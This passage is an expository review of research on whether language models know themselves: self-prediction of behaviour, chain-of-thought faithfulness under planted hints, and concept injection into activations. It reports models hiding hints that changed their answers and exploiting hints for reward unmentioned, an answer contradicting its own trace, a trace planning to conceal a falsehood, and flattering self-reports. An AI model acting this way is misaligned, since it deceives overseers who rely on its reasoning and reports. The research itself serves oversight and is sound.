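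In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey says he thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because each has access to its own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think these experiments show that a model is aware of how it processes a text.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a simpler case of introspection. They asked Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, was high or low. They count a correct judgement as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the judgement.

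Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like reporting a fever after reading a thermometer that somebody else has used on you, since anyone could read the thermometer. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote "factual", "crazy" or ordinary sentences about elephants, unicorns and video-game creatures called murlocs. The models nearly always judged their sampling temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. However, neither kind of judgement was more accurate than guessing, so the result is weaker evidence that models lack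 special access to their own settings than it would be if both kinds had been equally accurate and better than guessing.

A model could in principle have evidence of its temperature that outsiders lack. The setting takes effect after the model has computed its probabilities, so a high temperature makes it write words to which it gave low probabilities. A model that detected this could estimate its temperature better than an outsider with different probabilities. These four models showed no sign of doing so.

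### Nine tests of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own broader tendencies, such as how often they give in to pressure, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour on nine public tests. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each of the three larger models with and without written reasoning and counted these runs separately, for a total of twelve entries.

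In the sycophancy test, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. Whenever it is right, a simulated user insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. Blandfort and Pawar score a prediction method by correlating its predicted rates with the measured rates across 23 subjects they held back for the final test. A method that ranks the subjects correctly therefore scores well even if all its figures are too low.

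Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never change its answer in any subject. This prediction scored zero because it was the same for every subject and so could not rank them. When the researchers showed Llama the exact questions and asked for a prediction on each, the correlation rose to 0.20. The other models' average rates of changing their answers were a better predictor of Llama's rates, with a correlation of 0.37.

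Even a perfect predictor would not reach 1, because a rate measured on 20 answers is partly chance. Suppose a model's true rates average 30% and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The random error in each measured rate is also about 10 points, so about half the variation in the measurements is noise. The highest correlation anyone could expect is the noise ceiling:

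ceiling = √reliability

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same rates. It is about 0.5 here, so someone who knew every true rate would score only about 0.7. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling on scores for each model on each test by simulating repeated measurements, and dropped the cases with a reliability below 0.5.

These are the average correlations on the final test data:

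| Measured behaviour | Model about itself, description only | Model about itself, exact items | About AI agents in general, exact items | Other models about themselves, exact items | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring some demographic groups in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
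| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
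| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Average over all models and tests | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Models could barely predict their own behaviour from a description of the situation. They did better when given the exact items, but the typical correlation was only 27% of the noise ceiling.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The third column of correlations shows the generic-subject control, in which the model receives the same items but predicts what "capable AI agents in general" would do instead of what it would do itself. If the model had knowledge of its own tendencies, these predictions should have been less accurate than its predictions about itself. The two were about equally accurate, with a difference of 0.03 in favour of the general question and a confidence interval from 0.10 in its favour to 0.03 against it.

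Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with the average of other models' answers about themselves (0.35) than with its own answers (0.24). This comparison favours the other models, because an average of several models' answers contains less random error than one model's answers. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

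The figure of 0.53 for other models' measured behaviour isn't a fair target for self-reports either, since someone has to run the tests on those models to get it. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular:

self-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / ceiling)²

On exam questions the share was only about 0.04, because all the models found the same subjects hard, so that test could hardly have revealed even perfect self-knowledge. The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, but that test had just seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each conversation. The demographic test is more informative because it had 33 conditions and a share of 0.76, and the models saw everything that defined each decision. In that test, asking about "you" and asking about AI agents in general still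 gave the same correlation, 0.26.

Models may have some self-knowledge. After accounting for other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated with its own behaviour at 0.12 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). But a model could also achieve this small correlation by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave models their own measured rates in some conditions and asked them to predict the rest. The average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same record. Claude Sonnet 4 might be a better forecaster, so they also had each of the six smaller models make predictions from the records of all six. The models did no better with their own record (0.24) than with another model's (0.25).

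The people who chose homes did beat observers who had seen the same choices, but they were describing choices they had just made, after being told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The language models were predicting behaviour they had no memory of, so the two results don't show that people have a faculty that models lack.

### A more flattering answer about "you"

Models did predict different rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for "you" were 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were given a description of the test, and 0.09 lower when they were given the exact items. On the exam questions, where a high rate is good, their predictions for "you" were higher. Blandfort and Pawar ran this comparison after seeing the final results, so they present it as descriptive rather than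 as a test of an earlier prediction.

Self-reports from a description were also too low on average, by 0.19 across all tests and by 0.42 for forbidden tools. But a more flattering answer can also be more accurate. For picking wrong answers that earn points, the model's predictions about itself were only 2 percentage points below its real rate, while predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points above it. The predictions about itself still didn't identify the subjects in which it would do this more often.

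The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. A model may take "Would you change your answer?" as a request to state its policy, and a question about a hundred AI agents as a request for an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, changing only who the final question was about reduced the share of answers that were exactly zero from 72% to 49%. Similarly, a shop assistant who says she would never lie to a customer may be making a promise more than a forecast, but anyone who relies on it as a forecast will still be misled if she lies.

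Alternatively, models may have accurate information about their bad behaviour and withhold it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would engage in. The researchers compare its totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour to estimate its answer about that behaviour, so the model never has to admit to it directly. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. One prompt, written in slang and with a remark that models do this all the time, did get informative answers about forbidden tools from one model, but not from the others. The researchers accept that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

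### Larger models and fine-tuning

The larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, their self-reports from a description scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to exclude a modest improvement. When given the exact items, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32, but the larger models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

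The comparison leaves out blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction, which are among the behaviours people most want to predict. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never did any of these in the 24 scenarios, each run 20 times, so there were no differences between scenarios to predict. Blandfort and Pawar can't tell whether these models would also behave well outside a test or had recognised that they were being tested.

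They also fine-tuned each of four models on its own records to teach it about itself. All four became better at predicting their own acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". Models differ widely in this gap, so general knowledge about AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

But the training also changed the gaps, by 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 for a Gemma model. A model can therefore learn its record correctly but describe how it behaved before the training. Measuring it again and training it on the new record may change its behaviour again.

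Fine-tuning can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After the training, Llama's self-reports on the demographic test improved by 0.22. But the training had also made Llama more typical, which improved predictions of its behaviour from other models' behaviour by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could be a gain in self-knowledge, and the gains didn't extend consistently to other tests.

A final experiment used Binder and colleagues' method of training a model to predict features of its individual answers. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common feature. Its score for self-reports about broader tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

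Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model already computes the features of its next answer while preparing to give it, so training only has to connect that information to the report. But a model may not hold a rate across many situations, such as how often it abandons correct answers about law, in any form it could report. It might have to simulate many conversations and count. This could also explain why models trained on random preferences did better. A preference for small flats affects every choice in the same direction, so a model can store it once and use it for both choosing and reporting.

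### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone chooses, and "stated" when they learn it by asking. Some researchers have found persistent gaps between the two in language models, but others have found that stated preferences or values predict behaviour in particular settings. Blandfort and Pawar cite five such studies from 2025 and 2026, led by Katarina Slama, Tim Hua, Yu Ying Chiu, Mantas Mazeika and Richard Ren.

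Critics accept these results but object that the studies didn't test whether other models' behaviour, or a description of AI assistants in general, would have predicted each model's behaviour as well as its own statements did. Suppose every assistant states that it would refuse to help build a bomb, and every assistant does refuse. Each model's statement predicts its behaviour perfectly, but so does any other model's statement. This may not matter to a developer who only wants an accurate forecast.

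Studies also differ in what they count as behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. From these choices it estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that rises with how much the model prefers it. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices between pairs that had not been used to estimate them. This shows that the models answered consistently, but both the utilities and the choices came from the same kind of question. The study also tested whether the preferences affected what the models did, and its subtitle describes the result as a "utility-behavior gap".

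*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with their choices in games where those choices affected the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff and the environment. It used only the last round of each game, because earlier choices might reflect a plan for later rounds as well as a preference. Preferences estimated from the models' answers still failed to predict their choices accurately. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff, while its effect for the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

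*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found better evidence of self-knowledge. It compared models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations by models from other families, which saw only the inputs and outputs. A third group of models then used the explanations to predict what the original model would do. The original model's own explanations helped them more, even when the outside models were stronger. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own reasoning traces, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any.

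This result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because a model can explain a particular answer using whatever it computes when it processes that question again, without an estimate of how often it behaves that way across many situations. The outsiders came from different model families, so the study leaves open Song's question of whether a near-copy of the model could have explained it just as well.

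## Hints in the prompt: whether a model's written reasoning names what changed its answer

An explanation can help someone predict a model's other answers and still leave out what produced the answer it explains. Researchers look for such omissions in reasoning traces with the hint test. They plant a hint in a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, a model can answer the same question with and without the hint, with no memory of the other attempt, so experimenters can see which answers changed.

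### Counting mentions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions. An experimenter asks them all again in new context windows, this time adding that a professor favours one of the options, which the experimenter has picked at random. Some invented results:

| Answer when the professor's view is included | Questions | Traces that mention the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the professor's option | 200 | 80 |
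| Was the professor's option both times | 250 | 25 |
| Some other option | 550 | not counted |

The faithfulness rate covers only the answers that moved to the hinted option:

faithfulness rate = (moved answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all moved answers) = 80/200 = 40%

If the experimenter had counted every answer that matched the hint, the rate would have been 105/450, or 23%. But the model had already chosen the professor's option on 250 of those questions without any hint, so a trace that doesn't mention the professor on those questions omits nothing that changed the answer. Including those questions can also inflate the rate. If the model had mentioned that a professor agreed with it in 225 of those 250 traces, the combined rate would have been 68%.

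Some answers may also move by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. If 20 of the 200 would have moved to the hinted option anyway, and none of their traces mentioned the professor, the rate for answers that the hint changed would be 80/180, or 44%. Experimenters can reduce this by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word.

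### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put biases into the prompt, for example by arranging worked examples so that the positions of their answers followed a pattern, or by crediting an answer to an expert. This shifted models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models rarely mentioned the biases. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models' reasoning as rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

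Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested whether this training makes the traces more faithful. It used planted cues because a model's full reasoning process may be too complex to establish. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the 2025 paper found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models.

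Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models usually didn't mention the hints that changed their answers. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, they added six kinds of hint to exam and science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly and then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

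These rates may depend on hints being misleading. Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young suggests that the model's reports depend on whether it classifies a hint as good or bad. Helpful hints may also be easier to leave out, because a model can write a valid argument for a right answer without mentioning the hint, but may have little except the hint to support a wrong one. A high acknowledgment rate for misleading hints is therefore poor evidence that a model would mention a hint that helped it.

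### Twelve open models and five written hints

Young repeated Chen's test on 12 open models from nine families, using 498 questions. All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. An answer counted as influenced only if it differed from the model's answer without the hint and matched the hinted option. Hints given in words influenced 10,276 answers. A sixth hint, which reordered the options so that the hinted one always came first, influenced only 186, and he left it out of the main comparison.

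Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. Among influenced answers, the acknowledgment rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each word explained only about 7% of the variation in this rate between models. Newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen acknowledged the hint more often than older ones from the same families, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

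In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about a stolen answer key included an instruction to use the information. He adds that the model may have changed since the earlier test and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model became more faithful.

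The faithfulness rate also doesn't show how often a model fails to acknowledge an influence, since that depends on how often hints change its answers. Hints in words changed 1,308 of Qwen3.5-27B's answers, and the judge found no acknowledgement in 31.7% of those traces, or about 415. Seed-1.6-Flash had a much worse rate, but hints changed only 612 of its answers, so about 369 traces lacked an acknowledgement. Someone choosing between the two models might care more about these totals than about the rates.

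### What counts as mentioning a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young also used a cheaper method to judge the traces. A program searched each one for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and a panel of three language models judged the traces in which it found nothing. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared the results on the same 10,276 answers. The phrase search alone gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the search and panel together gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The differences were much larger for some hints:

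| Hint | Influenced answers | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the question give it as the answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives it | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

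The search and Claude disagreed about 885 of the traces that followed the professor's hint, and in 883 of those only the search found an acknowledgement. In a typical case, the tested model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that the analysis also leads to B. The search counts the mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, but Claude does not, because the model presents the chemistry as the reason for its answer.

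Young considers both readings defensible. But all these answers changed when the professor was mentioned in the prompt, so a trace that attributes the choice of B to independent analysis is probably wrong about why the model chose it. If a faithful trace is one that names what changed the answer, Claude's stricter standard is closer to the right one, though Claude may not have applied it correctly. It counted a trace that called an option consistent with "the expected format" as acknowledging the answer-key tags, which seems generous. No human judged the traces, so we don't know how often either method was wrong.

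The choice of judge also affects conclusions about which hints models leave out. With the search and panel, models acknowledge the professor hint most often. In *Lie to Me*, however, Young uses Claude's verdicts to argue that models acknowledge social pressure, from a professor or from their own earlier answer, less readily than breaking rules. He suggests that deference conflicts with the independent reasoning models were trained to show, whereas training may encourage them to flag stolen answers.

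The model rankings also change. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the search and panel but seventh with Claude, and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the test more generally, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might make the model notice a real consideration, which it then describes and relies on. The trace would correctly report that consideration but leave out what drew the model's attention to it.

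### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

Users often see only a model's final answer, which can leave out a hint that the trace mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched traces and answers separately for words related to each hint. It used almost the same cases, 10,506 in total with the reordered options included.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
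|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the most extreme case. Its traces contained hint-related words 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. The prompt had asked it to select exactly one option, and it often answered with a single letter and no explanation, so most of this gap doesn't come from false explanations.

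Other answers did mislead. In one question about diabetic patients with catheters, the hint favoured an option that contradicted standard medical knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that the evidence supported a different option, but its answer defended the hinted one with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. The participants who explained the wrong photograph also gave reasons that hadn't led to their choice, but they apparently didn't know it, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had just written down the evidence against its answer. One GPT-OSS trace even included a plan to avoid saying in the final explanation that the hinted option was false.

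The word search overstates how often traces acknowledge the hint. Young calls it conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also count words that have nothing to do with the hint. "Consistent" counts as a mention of the model's earlier answer, and "evaluation" as a mention of the grader. A trace of several thousand words is much more likely to contain such a word than a one-line answer is. About 6.5% of the cases reached a length limit, which may have cut off answers that would have mentioned the hint. These problems probably inflate the gap between traces and answers, though they can't explain answers like the one about catheters.

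### Preferences in emails and search results

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message. A model that works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, also reads emails, notes and web pages that may influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether traces mention such influences. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can learn whether the user is liberal or conservative from either the user's message or the result of a tool call. In both places, the information appears either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it.

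They tested 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. A trace passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so merely noting that the user was conservative wasn't enough. They also calculated how often a model followed a preference without recording that decision:

unrecorded following = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose trace records the decision)

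If half the answers match the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, then one answer in five matches the preference without a record of the decision in its trace (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it from raw material than when they were given a summary. They followed a preference without recording the decision 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool. A second judge found a higher rate of recorded decisions for every model but confirmed the main pattern. Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain why models recorded fewer decisions with raw material, since a difference remained when they rated it as clear as the summary.

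However, some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Each scenario appears both with a preference for one side and with a preference for the other, so a model that ignored the preferences and always took the same side would match them half the time. The actual rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by using only scenarios in which the model took no firm side without a cue, but the added material could also make a model take a firmer stance for some other reason. If preferences from tools influence models less, a larger share of the matches will be coincidences, and models will be right not to mention tailoring in those traces. The matching rate was lowest for preferences that models had to infer from tool results, which fits this explanation.

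Prompting models to attribute each piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer didn't reliably fix the omissions. The gap between tools and users narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because they became worse at recording the influence of preferences that came from the user.

### Working out an answer or explaining it afterwards

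A model may use its written reasoning, or trace, to reach an answer, as a person uses paper for long division, or its activations may settle the answer early so that the trace only justifies it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these cases by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changed too. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, whose traces averaged four sentences.

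They first cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer without the last three sentences, it probably didn't need them. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without a trace, but reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%.

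In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the share with at least four was 7.2%. They changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the written steps. The results varied between tasks in much the same way as in the first test.

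Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a trace might help for reasons unrelated to its content. Replacing it with a row of dots gave the model as much room to compute but didn't improve its accuracy, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on information hidden in its exact phrasing.

Cutting or altering a trace tests something different from planting a hint. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to choose favourable assumptions, and its trace calculates the hinted answer from them without mentioning the professor. Changing the calculation would change the answer, so the trace passes Lanham's test but fails the hint test. Conversely, a trace written after the answer was settled can still give the true reason, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor who recognises measles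 at a glance can correctly explain afterwards that she went by the rash.

How much an answer depends on its trace varies with the model and the method. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models relied less on their traces on most tasks, perhaps because they could do more without writing. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models changed their answers much more often after a corrupted step if they had first broken the question into smaller ones. Modern traces are far longer than four sentences, so these results may not apply directly to them. Young cites two studies from 2026 that suggest reasoning models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends.

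Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at dependence within the trace. They work out which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on those steps (D₂) and how much on anything else earlier in the trace (D₁):

unfaithful share = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

The unfaithful share will be high if, for example, a model presents the last line of a proof as following from step 3, but its probability of writing that line depends heavily on an unrelated remark in step 1. In mathematics and questions that require several facts, answers with a higher unfaithful share were consistently more uncertain, but not consistently more likely to be wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace shows how the model reached it.

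All these tests rely on a model's text or its probabilities. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, which may not be the same as whether they describe what happens inside the model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. For a Qwen3 model, a language model judge scored between 0.44 and 0.67 on five data sets, and cutting the trace short scored between 0.51 and 0.72. A classifier that used the model's activations averaged about 0.75. It was trained on labelled traces, so it would also have learned any mistakes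 in the labels, but the comparison suggests that activations contain evidence of unfaithfulness that a reader of the trace can miss.

### Learning from an unfaithful trace

In August 2025, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a trace can be highly informative even if it is unfaithful. Their argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps. A model can follow "the professor favours B" without writing anything about it. If the hint were a long calculation whose result gave the suggested answer, the model would probably have to do the calculation in the trace, where a reader could see it. Failing to mention a simple hint is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out a complicated plan without leaving signs of it. Lanham's algebra results support this argument, since altering the written steps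 often changed the answer. But as models improve, fewer tasks may require written steps.

A trace can also be useful for predicting other answers. To measure how much it helps, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares other models' predictions about altered versions of a question, made with and without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

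If the predictors are right about 70% of the altered questions without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 8 percentage points. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists measuring this gain as one of the main ways to test faithfulness, alongside testing whether the answer depends on the trace. The result depends on which alterations the researchers choose. A trace that analyses the chemistry but never mentions the professor might help predict the model's answer when the chemicals change, but it would help much less if the professor switched to option C.

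There is less comparable evidence about the most capable models of late 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness in different ways. Among other documents on reasoning traces, it cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in research papers but doesn't regularly include such tests in its safety reports. Mayne and colleagues have evaluated 18 frontier models from outside the companies, which allowed them to use the same test on every model. *Transparency Disclosures* also recommends comparing a model's scores before and after the later rounds of training, to show whether that training made its traces less faithful.

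## Reports about states planted inside a model

Hint tests compare a model's account of itself with its answers. Researchers can also compare that account with the computation inside the model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model roughly estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

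Nobody could have found this mismatch from the model's answers, because both methods give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without them. If so, its explanation is a theory about how people add, much like the shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson thought people use to explain themselves.

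The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it finds may be an artifact of the tools. Tracing sometimes supports the model's account, though. The researchers found the intermediate step inside Claude when it wrote out steps for the square root of 0.64. But when Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of any calculation.

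In these cases the researchers had to reconstruct the process before they could judge the report. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this by planting a state in a model and asking the model about it.

### Adding a concept to the activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the technique concept injection. For the concept of bread, it works like this:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
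2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remaining list of numbers, the concept vector, represents what is particular to bread.
3. In a new context window, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. On injection trials, add the vector to the activations at that layer while the model reads the question and replies:

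new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before it mentioned the concept. He tested nine Claude models with 50 random words, and another Claude model judged the responses.

| Models | Successes at the best layer and strength | False alarms without an injection |
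|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Other released Claude models | lower | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusing requests | varied | sometimes frequent |
| Base models, before assistant training | no more than their false alarms | fairly frequent |

A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much more informative than a "no". If half the trials contain an injection and a model detects 20% of them with no false alarms, an injection is certain after a "yes" and still 44% likely after a "no". But zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

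The injection plainly influenced some of the denials. With the vector for "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The successes also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

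### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey says a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state is accurate and grounded, and also meets two further criteria:

- **Internality:** the state affects the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

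Internality excludes a report from a model that notices it has written three sentences about bread and concludes that someone has injected the concept of bread. The last criterion excludes an answer that is accurate, grounded and internal if the model didn't register anything about itself before giving it. For example, an experimenter might stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies "love".

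This is why Lindsey asks whether there is an injected thought before asking what it is. An urge to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". It could still lead to one if saying "yes" were the easiest way to start talking about bread. So he also tried a prompt that invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. The vectors also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. He accepts that these controls are only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

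### Disowning a word that someone else supplied

In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model what word a sentence brought to mind, but wrote the model's answer himself. When he wrote "bread" after an unrelated sentence and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

He then added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations as it read the sentence, before the word appeared. The model often accepted "bread" as its own answer and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, didn't have the same effect. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

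This resembles the experiments with swapped photographs, except that people usually accepted the wrong face without any such intervention, whereas the model usually rejected the wrong word until the experimenter altered its earlier state. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word. If so, its judgement was based on an internal state, even though it confabulated the reason it gave. A person could also remember which flat she had chosen but invent the reason.

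The effect peaked just over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, while detection of injected thoughts peaked about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for particular kinds of self-report. If so, a model's success at one kind is poor evidence that it will succeed at another.

### Unusual prompts mistaken for injections

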